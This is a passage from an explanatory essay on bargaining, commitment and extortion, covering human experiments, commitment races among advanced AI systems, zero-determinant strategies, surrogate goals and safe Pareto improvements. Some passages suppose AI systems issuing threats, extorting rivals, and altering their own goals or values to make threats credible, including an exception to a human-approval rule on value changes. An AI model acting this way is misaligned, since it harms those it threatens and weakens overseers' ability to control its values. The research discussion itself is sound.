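People don't always use the power to commit as aggressively as these models predict. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 participants at a German university bargained in pairs over 12 euros. One person proposed a division, and the other set the smallest share she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In a second version, the responder could first bind herself publicly to a minimum. In a third, both could bind themselves at the same time. Everyone played 16 rounds, each with a different partner.

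A selfish responder who can commit to a demand should ask for 10 euros, since the proposer can get 2 without her. No responder asked for that much. Their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros, close to an equal split, and were even closer to it when the proposer could commit too. In the late rounds of both versions with commitment, almost all pairs reached a deal. Without commitment, proposers asked for more and responders still often turned them down.

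Chlaß and Miettinen think the most likely explanations are reciprocity and a concern that both players have similar opportunities. An equal split of cash is also easy to find, and people had 16 rounds to learn what strangers would demand. Two parties in a single large dispute might have neither advantage, especially if they disagreed about what counted as equal.

### Why parties might commit before they think

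Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could fall into a worse kind of race, in which they make binding commitments before they understand what they are doing. The argument concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats, even those made only because they were expected to give in.

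Reputation usually limits this. A child who cares only about consequences may still refuse to give a bully lunch money, because paying once would invite more demands. But if the stakes in a single encounter are high enough, or few others will hear about it, reputation may not matter much. In that case, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

A participant can in effect commit first even if it binds itself later. Suppose A will bind itself in March and B in June. In February, A works out that B will demand 60 whatever happens, so in March A binds itself to 40. B has in effect moved first, because A's choice depended on B's but not the reverse. A lost the larger share because it understood its opponent. It could have avoided this by binding itself to 60 in January, before it had studied B.

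This gives each party a reason to commit while it still knows little about the other. Both would do better if they first learned more about the world and each other, but each fears that what it learns will make it concede. Kokotajlo compares this to the temptation to stop early in the centipede game.

Even a commitment meant to be defensive can cause a disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about bargaining and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly because they rely on different theories of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, they find themselves committed to war.

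Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but suppose A and B have 100 litres of water to share, and B can store only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have received. That maximum is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. There are respectable arguments for both rules. But if A has committed to fight for its 67 and B for its 50, they can't both get what they consider fair.

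### Would clever parties see the danger?

Kokotajlo argues that an agent clever enough to make such commitments would still make them sooner than was wise, even if it saw that they could end in disaster, because it would weigh that danger against the advantage of committing early. It might be more intelligent than we are in most ways but not yet have thought of some important objection.

Foresight should still help somewhat. In the game with demands of 60 and 40, a party gains by demanding 60 only if the other is at least 80 per cent likely to demand 40. A party that remembers its opponent is reasoning the same way should doubt that the opponent is that likely to demand 40. This would stop both parties from demanding 60 every time, but it wouldn't get them below the 4 per cent failure rate of the third equilibrium unless they had a way to decide who should yield. With demands of 90 and 10,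 the same reasoning leaves a failure rate of 64 per cent.

Kokotajlo thinks the rarity of brutal threats and costly fights among people today is only weak evidence that AI systems will avoid them, because an AI might be able to make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code and prove to others that it had done so. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputations. And people do make threats and fight when no government restrains them. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the most likely outcome, or that he is certain the problem is a big one.

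### Agents that decide in advance how to use what they learn

Some researchers hope that a better decision theory would remove the incentive to race. An "updateless" agent responds to new information in whatever way would have looked best before the information arrived. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin and ask you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she will give you $1,000, but only if she has correctly predicted that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying on heads is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

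Such an agent could also decide in advance to refuse extreme demands, and then keep to that decision. A rival who knew this would gain nothing by making one. The agent wouldn't need to rush to commit, since it would act as though it had made all its decisions at the start.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, objects that the agent's initial beliefs might be wrong. Suppose A and B each start out 90 per cent sure that the other will demand only 40. Each expects 54 from demanding 60 and 49 from demanding 40, so each adopts the policy of demanding 60 whatever it later learns. When they meet, each discovers that the other won't yield. An agent that hadn't committed would now back down and take 40, but A and B keep to their policies and get nothing.

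In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. They respond to it as their past selves would have wanted, so it can't undermine their plans. Soto agreed that they can learn and act on what they learn. But they must use their initial beliefs to decide when to do so. An agent that adjusts to its opponent's actions will avoid some fights but be open to exploitation. Agents with different initial beliefs will make this tradeoff differently, and their policies may then clash.

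Another participant suggested a compromise in which agents act on whatever they can calculate, but respond to observations only as they would have planned beforehand. That way, thinking never puts them at a disadvantage. Soto replied that this would work if everybody did it, but some agents might commit before they had thought long enough to reach the same view.

Soto also questions the expectation that superintelligent agents will be able to coordinate because they can do so much else. As a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but not to beat a copy of themselves. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, since more intelligent parties are better both at making agreements robust and at finding ways to take a little more for themselves.

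The comparison with Go may be too pessimistic, because one Go player can win only if the other loses, whereas both bargainers want to avoid a collision. Some of their extra ability would therefore go towards avoiding one. But their ability to do this wouldn't necessarily grow faster than their ability to exploit each other. Soto accepts that it might, and points out that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to coordinate easily is assuming that it will.

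### A chance to withdraw

If the trouble comes from commitments that nobody can undo, parties might agree to a waiting period. A protocol called Boomerang would have them register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which would make each one binding only after a fixed delay. Suppose the delay is one minute. A registers a demand for 60, and a second later B does the same without having seen A's. Under ordinary rules, both would now get nothing. Under the protocol:

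1. Before its minute is up, each party sends the system a sealed decision to keep its demand or withdraw it.
2. B registered second, so B may make its decision depend on A's. It can choose to withdraw if A keeps its demand.
3. After both deadlines, the system applies the decisions. If A has kept its demand, B's lapses and B can accept 40.

The decisions have to be sealed because otherwise A would rush to show that it would keep its demand, and the parties would be racing again. The protocol also discourages leaks by letting anyone who learns of a decision early, including a rival, cancel the commitment.

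The parties would still race to register first, because the first can expect 60 and the other 40. But a close finish would no longer necessarily leave both with nothing. B might also refuse to withdraw, either because it hopes A will lose its nerve or because it wants a reputation for ruthlessness. The hardest problem is that parties can bind themselves outside the system, where there is no waiting period. Everyone else would have to make this unattractive, perhaps by refusing to deal with anyone who did it. Each would prefer to leave enforcement to others, so the waiting period would depend on solving another collective action problem.

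How parties get out of their commitments also matters. Chlaß and Miettinen report that if backing down is a deliberate choice with a known penalty, theory predicts an efficient outcome, and commitment affects only who gets what. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, modelled commitments that lapse at random times, after which a negotiator can make a new one. In that model, negotiators agree only after a war of attrition. A waiting period seems closer to the first case, though it would be much less useful if withdrawing damaged a party's reputation.

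### Taking time before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that the parties may not need to hurry. The post is about artificial superintelligences (ASIs) so far apart that they can learn about each other only by simulation. According to the post, such a system can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates the other. Each would then make a moderate demand without having seen the other's, and follow a rule that kept a small overlap between their demands from leading to catastrophe.

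The author soon became less confident, and in an update to the post on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because a system might imagine its rival accurately by accident while thinking about something else. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A system that has decided to resist every extreme demand would do better to make one exception and yield to any rival that committed itself without knowing about the exception. The exception can't have encouraged such a rival, so it seems to do no harm. But if many systems reason this way, a rival that stubbornly commits in ignorance will win after all, and the race may begin again. The author still thinks the rule could limit the damage from small overlaps.

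The proposal also applies to fewer cases than its title suggests. Neighbouring states or competing companies can't easily avoid learning about each other while they think. If two parties do commit without learning about each other, they are playing the demand game described at the beginning of this section. Plenty of time to think helps them only if it leads them to compatible ideas of a fair share.

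### Power, speed and intelligence

Participants can race to commit first only if they can make binding commitments. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't bind herself to carry it out. If she could have, she might have died, even with a toddler's ordinary intelligence. Being cleverer would not have made her more dangerous unless it also gave her that ability.

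Two programs that read each other before they act can make their commitments depend on each other's and avoid a collision, provided those commitments are compatible, so more power to commit doesn't always make things worse. The dangerous commitments are those that a party makes alone, without knowing what the other has done, and can't take back. In the 2008 model, improving reliability from 50 to 90 per cent raises the chance of conflict from 25 to 81 per cent. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways advanced AI systems might bind themselves and discusses the practical problems with each, so such systems may well end up with some kinds of commitment and not others.

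Early commitment can also help. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they are still uncertain about the future. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of gaining control of a resource worth 100, and both would rather have a certain 50 than gamble. They can agree today to share it equally. Once they know who will control it, the winner has no reason to sign. But jointly committing to terms both countries have seen is very different from each country committing to its own demand.

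How quickly parties can commit matters mainly relative to how quickly they can see each other's commitments. In the letters example, faster delivery made collisions rare, while faster preparation made them common. Machines that decide in milliseconds might therefore collide more often than human negotiators if others needed days to verify their commitments.

Given time, more intelligent parties should be better at recognising dangerous commitments and finding terms both can accept. But a party that can predict its rival well also has more reason to bind itself before making that prediction. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether parties understand bargaining before they can bind themselves permanently. When Kokotajlo first read about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he could not bind himself to that.

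## Threats, extortion and ways to make failed bargaining less costly

A party can benefit from committing to a strategy without announcing a demand. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it can follow a fixed rule under which the other player earns most by always cooperating but still gets a much smaller share of the gains. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that such rules exist, though most people who studied the game had assumed for decades that they didn't.

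### A rule that fixes the ratio of two scores

Press and Dyson called their rules zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. Suppose A and B play for a very long time with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual defection gives each of them 1 per round, so we can measure their gains from there. In Press and Dyson's example, A uses an "extortion factor" of 3, which means that A's average gain will be three times B's. To achieve this, A looks only at the last round and then cooperates with the probability in the third column:

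| Last round | A's gain minus 3 × B's gain | Chance that A cooperates next | Change in A's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| A cooperated, B defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In the top row, for instance, A has just cooperated and will do so again with probability 22/26, a change of −4/26. A can't keep becoming more or less cooperative forever, so over a long game these changes average out to zero. Each change is 1/26 of the number in the second column, so that column must average zero too. A's average gain is therefore three times B's whatever B does, even if B remembers every round and predicts A's behaviour perfectly.

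If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so A averages 3.73 points per round and B averages 1.91. If B always defects, both average 1. B will therefore learn to cooperate in every round if it merely tries things out and keeps doing what raises its score, and A will gain three points for each point B gains.

According to Press and Dyson, only a player with a theory of mind, who thinks about what the opponent is thinking, can do better. Such a player would see that the game has become an ultimatum, in which A has proposed a division and B can accept it or leave both with little. If B defects until A plays fairly, B loses 0.91 points per round and A loses 2.73. If A cares about its score and can still change its strategy, it should give way, and both can then get 3. But if A can't change, B loses points by refusing and gains nothing. Recognising extortion is therefore useful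 only against an opponent who can respond, and the players are again competing to commit first. The Aperiodical, a mathematics site, points out that two players who both adopt the extortionate rule get stuck in permanent defection.

### How people responded to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested these rules on 60 German biology students. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing that the opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, in the same proportions as above. Some programs were extortionate, with a factor of 3 or 1.5. Others were generous, bearing most of the loss whenever the players fell short of full cooperation. Against every program, a student could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

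The extortionate programs outscored every student they played but earned less than the generous programs. Programs with an extortion factor of 3 averaged 19 cents per round, compared with 24 cents for the most generous ones. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortionate programs and 68 per cent against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students who faced an extortionate program never cooperated.

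This cost both sides money. When a student cooperated 10 per cent less often against the strongest extortioner, the student lost about 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9. Slow learning might explain some of the students' reluctance to cooperate, but the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, so Hilbe and colleagues think concern for fairness was important. The students may not have recognised the extortion. They cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected. This simple habit was enough to make the sophisticated extortion strategy unprofitable.

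Knowing more about the opponent can weaken this defence. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports experiments in which people played for longer and knew that they faced a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity, and by the end more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, perhaps because they saw no point in punishing a computer.

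People can also profit from extorting one another, but only under some conditions. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded where it was part of a Nash equilibrium and otherwise only made cooperation break down. Power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one member of each group could replace another, and 13 of the 29 people with this power became extortioners. They averaged 27 cents, compared with 22 for those who didn't extort, and their partners got only 16. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extortion was worthwhile only because the player who came out ahead received a bonus.

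A target can also commit to resisting. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies for doing this. An extortioner facing one gets the highest score by settling for equal payoffs. This protects the target only if the extortioner is the one who adapts.

### Changing one's own goals

Human extortioners have to convince their victims that they will carry out a threat, but an AI system might be able to change its own goals so that it wants to carry out its threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might change its goals to bargain, promise, threaten and resist blackmail more effectively.

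Suppose A threatens to burn down B's warehouse, which is worth 100 to B, unless B pays 30. Burning it would cost A 5 and gain it nothing, so B can expect A to back down if B refuses. But if A first changes its goals so that punishing a refusal is worth 6 to it, A will carry out the threat. If B can see this change, B does better by paying. The new goal has to apply only to refusals. If A enjoyed burning warehouses in general, it would want to burn this one even after B had paid, so B would have no reason to pay.

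B can change its goals too. It could stop caring about the warehouse, which would make the threat useless, but then it would also stop protecting the warehouse from ordinary fires. It could instead acquire an overriding desire never to give in. If A and B both make such changes without seeing the other's, A burns down the warehouse and both lose. Like other commitments, a change of goals risks conflict when neither party can see what the other has committed to.

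Miller and colleagues note that the method works only if others can at least partly observe an AI's goals. They also suggest that AIs in fierce competition might end up with nearly the same goals, because those goals influence other agents best. An AI would have some reason against changing its goals, since a version of itself with different goals might neglect its current ones. It should therefore make such a change only if the bargaining advantage is large enough.

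### Refusing just often enough

If B refused every unfair demand, it would get nothing whenever it met someone with a different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky proposed a less wasteful rule in his 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under this rule, a bargainer accepts an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one.

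In his example, you and another player would each get 12 from a deal you consider fair and 8 if you can't agree. You should refuse a deal that gives you 9 and the other player 14, because accepting it would reward unfair demands. But you can accept one that gives you 10 and the other player 11. The other player would have got 12 from the fair deal, so accepting doesn't encourage such demands.

Yudkowsky later suggested using chance to get the same effect. Suppose A demands 60 out of 100, B thinks 50 is fair, and both get nothing if B refuses. If B accepts with probability p, A expects 60p, which is less than 50 if p is below 5/6. B can therefore accept almost five times out of six, and A will still do slightly worse than if it had asked for 50. Larger demands call for more frequent refusals:

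| A's demand | B must accept less often than | B's average near that limit | Average lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 17 |
| 75 | 67% | 17 | 33 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 | 44 |

B always does better this way than by refusing outright, but worse than by always giving in to a demand that A has already made. B accepts the worse outcome to discourage A, and others like A, from making such demands.

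The limit also depends on what A gets if the talks fail. In the earlier dispute where war was worth 50 to A, suppose B considers 60 fair and A demands 70. A now expects 50 + 20p, so B has to refuse at least half the time to keep that from exceeding 60, and every refusal means war. If A would instead lose 100 from failure in the first example, B could accept a demand for 60 almost 94 per cent of the time. Graded refusal therefore causes the fewest failed talks when the opponent has a lot to lose.

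B also needs to be careful about second offers. Suppose A first demands 90, then offers an equal split if B refuses. If B accepts 90 about 56 per cent of the time and always takes the equal split, A averages 72. To prevent this, B has to commit either to turning down even a fair offer that follows an unfair one, or to explaining its rule beforehand and treating its first answer as final.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader suggested that each party should receive what the other thinks is its fair share. If A thinks a 60 to 40 split in its favor is fair and B thinks 50 to 50 is, A gets 50, B gets 40, and only 10 is wasted. But if A claimed that 90 to 10 was fair, it would still get 50, while B would get only 10. Another reader objected that a slightly spiteful A might do this to hurt B. Yudkowsky's rule prevents this by giving a party less the further its demand moves from a fair split.

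Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, has a more basic objection. The rule can discourage A from making a demand only if A knows about it in time. Suppose A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that B accepts any demand and a 10 per cent chance that B uses graded refusal. A then expects to get about 59 by binding itself to demand 60, so it does. If B turns out to use graded refusal, they fail to agree about one time in six, even though A, like the parties in Soto's example, chose sensibly given its beliefs.

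*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) therefore doesn't assume that parties predict each other correctly or settle into an equilibrium. It describes one possible countermeasure to early commitments, in which B refuses to receive any news of A's commitments until B can bind itself to a well-considered rule of its own. A then can't influence B by committing early, but if A does the same, neither can influence the other.

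### Making threats against something worthless

If some bargaining will fail however carefully the parties prepare, they could try to make failure less harmful. The simplest way would be for A to promise to drop its demand if it clashed with B's. But B could then exploit this by demanding a great deal, so A has reason to hold to its demand. A better arrangement would leave both sides' demands as they are and change only what happens after a clash.

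Suppose B hands its affairs to an AI agent. The agent cares about the warehouse as much as B does, and very slightly more about a certain heap of stones staying where it is. It gives in to threats against the heap as often as it would have given in to threats against the warehouse. If scattering stones is cheaper and easier than arson, A will now threaten the heap.

If the agent gives in 60 per cent of the time, A still collects 30 in those cases. In the other 40 per cent, A scatters some stones instead of burning a warehouse worth 100, so B's average loss falls from 58 to 18. If scattering the stones costs A 1, compared with 5 for burning the warehouse, A's average profit also rises, from 16 to 17.6.

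The heap of stones is a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

This works only if the agent really cares about the stones and A can tell. If the agent gave in less often to threats against the heap than to threats against the warehouse, A would go back to threatening the warehouse. If it gave in more often, B would be easier to exploit. B loses nothing when A scatters the stones, so B may be tempted to tell the agent to stop giving in, but then A would have no reason to threaten the heap.

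### Improvements that don't depend on how the parties bargain

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised this in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is "safe" if it does so whatever the parties would have done without it.

They consider owners who send delegates to bargain for them and can change the delegates' instructions, but can't put probabilities on how the delegates will behave. They assume only a few things about the delegates, for instance that they never choose a move that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

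In the earlier game, two parties each demand 90 or 10, and get nothing if both demand 90. Suppose the owners tell their delegates to bargain exactly as before, but to take 10 each after a clash and leave the other 80 untouched. Each owner then gains 10 whenever the delegates clash, and nothing changes when they agree. In the equilibrium where 64 per cent of encounters end in a clash, this raises each owner's average from 18 to 24.4. The owners don't need to know how often clashes happen or agree on what division is fair.

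A simulated war would serve the same purpose. Two countries would bargain as usual and, if they failed to agree, accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda of April 2026 lists possible precedents, including single combat between champions and "counting coup", a practice in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. The loser may still prefer to fight a real war, as Powell pointed out about drawing lots, so both sides would need to bind themselves to the result.

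*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines promises that others can check afterwards without reading a delegate's code. Each party might promise not to use certain moves, as in a disarmament treaty. Or the parties might commit to a particular real action for each possible result of a "token game", then play that game by only announcing moves. The paper gives efficient ways to search for safe improvements in some settings, but finds that the search is computationally hard in others. More capable parties might therefore find improvements that others would miss. The parties would still need some reason to keep their promises, such as a deposit.

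### Renegotiating after a clash

An arrangement may benefit both parties even though neither wants to adopt it. Party A might worry, for example, that party B will bargain harder once B knows that A has a fallback. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, looked for arrangements that each party would choose for itself. In their model, the parties submit programs that can read each other, as Tennenholtz's players did, but each party may be wrong about which programs the others will submit.

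In one of their examples, two people ask AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. This happens if each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot.

A renegotiation program adds a few steps to whatever program a party would have used otherwise:

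1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it bargains as it would have done anyway.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do to each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, it compares the improvement it would accept with the one the other program would accept.
4. If these match, it carries out the improvement. Otherwise it sticks to the original result.

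If both programs propose slot 3, the meeting takes place and each owner gets 1 instead of 0. But A's program might propose slot 1 and B's might propose slot 2, which would repeat the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program accept a set of outcomes. A's set contains outcomes that give B exactly 1 and A anything from 1 to 3. B's set contains the reverse. The two sets overlap at slot 3, so the assistants choose that. A still has a chance of getting its favourite, slot 1, because the assistants would have chosen it if B's set had also contained it.

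These sets work because A's offer gives B at most 1, the least B could get from any efficient outcome. B could have got that much by giving in to A completely, so the offer gives it no reason to bargain harder. Under DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumptions, each party does at least as well by adding these outcomes to its set. If both add them, each gets at least what it would have got by conceding everything. The researchers also show that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in general, because parties with certain beliefs may do no better.

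The guarantee protects against catastrophic conflicts but does little about ordinary waste. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, surrendering would leave A with nothing, while war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. The guarantee would not prevent this war, which wastes 20 of the prize's value. But if war would leave each side 500 worse off than surrendering would, the guarantee would spare both sides that loss.

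The proof also needs strong assumptions. The parties choose their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and can verify how each program would have responded to a different opponent. Each must also be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Even then, the proof shows only that renegotiating is never worse for a party than refusing to, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a party will renegotiate if it loses nothing by doing so.

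In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk questions the assumption about punishment, because a party might ignore the details of a program and bargain harder against anyone who renegotiates. The Center also reports a flaw in the version that uses sets. That version offers its fallback even to an opponent that has raised its demands, so opponents can exploit it. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the Center hasn't yet confirmed that the proof still works.

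### When a safety net encourages larger demands

An improvement can be safe for any given set of demands and still do harm if it changes what the parties demand. Suppose that in the earlier game with demands of 90 and 10, each party now gets 10 after a clash. If B demands 90, A gets 10 whether it demands 90 or 10. If B demands 10, A gets 90 by demanding 90 and only 50 by demanding 10. So A never does worse by demanding 90, and the same is true of B. If both always demand 90, each gets 10, which is less than the 18 they would have averaged without the improvement.

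This resembles the way insurance can make people careless, and a party that foresees it may refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might reassure such a party:

- **Participation independence:** A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part in the arrangement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** A makes the same demand that it would have made if it had known from the start that B wouldn't take part.

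The second condition is stricter than the first. If A demands 60 from everyone because it expects most of them to take part, A satisfies the first condition. But A violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 from a B that it knew would stay out. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

If it is, the order of events matters. If B already cares about the heap of stones when it decides how stubborn to be, it has something to lose and will be about as cautious as it was about the warehouse. But if B makes that decision before it starts to care about the stones, knowing that A will only ever scatter them, it can be reckless. A surrogate goal may therefore work only if B adopts it before making any other commitment about how to bargain.

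### How capable parties could lose the option

AI systems able to fight a catastrophic war could probably also work all this out. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that such systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without our help, but it worries that they, or the people in charge of them, might rule these improvements out before understanding them.

A hasty commitment could prevent an AI from later limiting the damage of failed bargaining. If an AI binds itself to fight anyone who refuses to give it 60 per cent, and makes no exception for renegotiation, it can't add one when it becomes wiser. Sensible precautions could have the same effect. In an example from the agenda, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give approval. The AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing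 an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask, and thinks this would add very little risk. Developers might still hesitate, because they would have to trust the AI to judge when the exception applied.

The parties could also unknowingly undermine each other's reasons to take part. For example, if an arrangement works only when both sides commit at the same time, one side may wait so long that the other no longer wants it. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument for renegotiation doesn't require simultaneous commitments, but the Center hasn't fully checked this.

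Gains in general ability may not make AI models good at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements early enough. According to the agenda, current models are mostly poor at it, even when given a good deal of background material, though this is an impression and not a measurement. Later models may well do better.

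## Why a less intelligent party may refuse a deal

Most of the arrangements described so far require both parties to understand them and to trust that they will last. A party that is less intelligent than the other, or expects to fall behind, can have two good reasons to refuse an offer that would benefit both. It may understand the offer but fear that the other side will soon be strong enough to take everything back. Or it may be unable to tell whether the offer is a trick. If this party became more intelligent, it could judge the offer better and would have less reason to fear a trick. But it would still fear losing power later, and might see that danger sooner.

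### Fear of losing power later

Suppose A and B have a prize of 100 to divide this year and another prize of 100 to divide next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes and the war costs each side 10. B is the stronger side for now and would win with probability 0.7. On average, war this year is worth

- to B: 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130
- to A: 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50

But A is growing quickly, and by next year B's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.1. Fighting for next year's prize will then be worth nothing to B (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so if A makes the offers, it will concede nothing. The most A can credibly offer B is all of this year's prize, which is only 100, so B attacks.

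Both sides would prefer a guaranteed split of 140 for B and 60 for A, and A may propose it sincerely. But B would have to receive at least 40 of its share next year, when A will no longer have any reason to pay it.

A deal is possible if B's chance of winning declines less. If it fell only to 0.5, war next year would be worth 40 to B, so A would have to concede 40 next year. A could then avoid war by offering B 90 this year, which would give B 130 in total and leave A with 70. When A makes the offers, peace is possible as long as B's chance of winning next year is at least 0.4.

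Fearon described preventive wars of this kind in 1995, and Powell gives a general condition for them. Fighting breaks out if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than war would waste. In the example, A could secure 50 by fighting this year and 80 by fighting next year, a rise of 30, and war wastes only 20. B would therefore attack even if it could make next year's offers itself.

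B also has to predict its own decline. Suppose B thinks its chance of winning might instead stay at 0.7, so that A would have to concede 60 next year. B then gains by attacking only if it thinks the decline is more than 50 per cent likely. Better foresight would keep B from starting a pointless war if A's growth was about to stall, but would make B more certain to attack if A was going to keep growing.

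A side can also lose power by stopping to negotiate. Suppose A and B are equally matched and dispute a prize of 100, but whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins, so attacking first has an expected value of 55 for either side, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because a side that negotiates instead of attacking gives the other the chance to attack first.

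### Losing power a little at a time

The two sides can bargain more easily if power shifts gradually. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one side, A, grows stronger with each piece of land it gains. As long as a small gain in land brings only a small gain in strength, the two sides never fight, even though A keeps demanding more.

Suppose the land yields 100 a year, both sides value next year's income 10 per cent less than this year's, and a war would cost B 200. Each side starts with half the land, and its chance of winning a war equals its share. The land's present and future income is worth 1,000 today, and B has an even chance of winning it all, so war is worth 500 − 200 = 300 to B.

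Now A demands another 2 per cent of the land. If B gives way, it gets 48 this year, and war next year would be worth 280 to it, or 252 in today's terms. Giving way is therefore worth 300, the same as fighting now. A can repeat the demand every year. After 15 years B has 20 per cent of the land, war is worth nothing to it, and A can take the rest. B can foresee this from the beginning, but it would not do better by fighting in any year.

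A sudden jump in A's strength changes the result. If the next 2 per cent of land included a mountain pass that raised A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, conceding it would be worth only 228 to B. B would fight to keep the pass unless A was willing to leave things as they were. Conceding land in instalments can prevent a war, but B may still lose everything.

### People who expect to become weaker

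*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested the theory of preventive war with 72 students. They played in anonymous pairs, dividing a prize of 1 in every round. One player made an offer, and the responder could accept it or start a lottery. The lottery cost each player 0.2, and the winner received the whole prize in that round and every later one. The responder had a 0.7 chance of winning a lottery started in the first round, but only a 0.3 chance if it started later. Each round led to another with probability 0.3 in the short version of the game and 0.7 in the long version.

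In the short version, a responder who cared only about money should have accepted a first offer of about 0.73 or more. In the long version, the lottery was worth about 2.13 to that responder at the start. Accepting the entire prize and then bargaining from a weaker position was worth only 1.56, so the responder should have refused every offer.

Each student met every other student in the session twice. In the second set of meetings, responders refused 63 per cent of first offers in the long version and 51 per cent in the short one, a difference that could be due to chance. Many refusals in the short version were probably responses to low offers, which averaged only 0.63. Among offers of at least 0.7, the difference was much clearer. Responders refused 61 per cent of these in the long version and 35 per cent in the short one. In the first set of meetings, the figures were 43 and 24 per cent.

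Experience with the game therefore brought people closer to the conflict the theory predicts. Tingley also had a class of students play the long version, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture made somewhat larger offers but weren't clearly more likely to refuse an offer.

A longer future makes cooperation harder here, although it makes cooperation easier in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. B has more years of weakness to fear, and winning now would settle matters for good. In a separate experiment, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) also found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

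The same fear can stop a government from making its country richer. Suppose a ruler collects 40 a year from a poor economy. A reform would double what the country produces, but it would also make the merchants powerful enough to depose the ruler. The merchants offer the ruler 60 a year in return for the reform. Nobody could make them pay once they held power, so the ruler blocks the reform.

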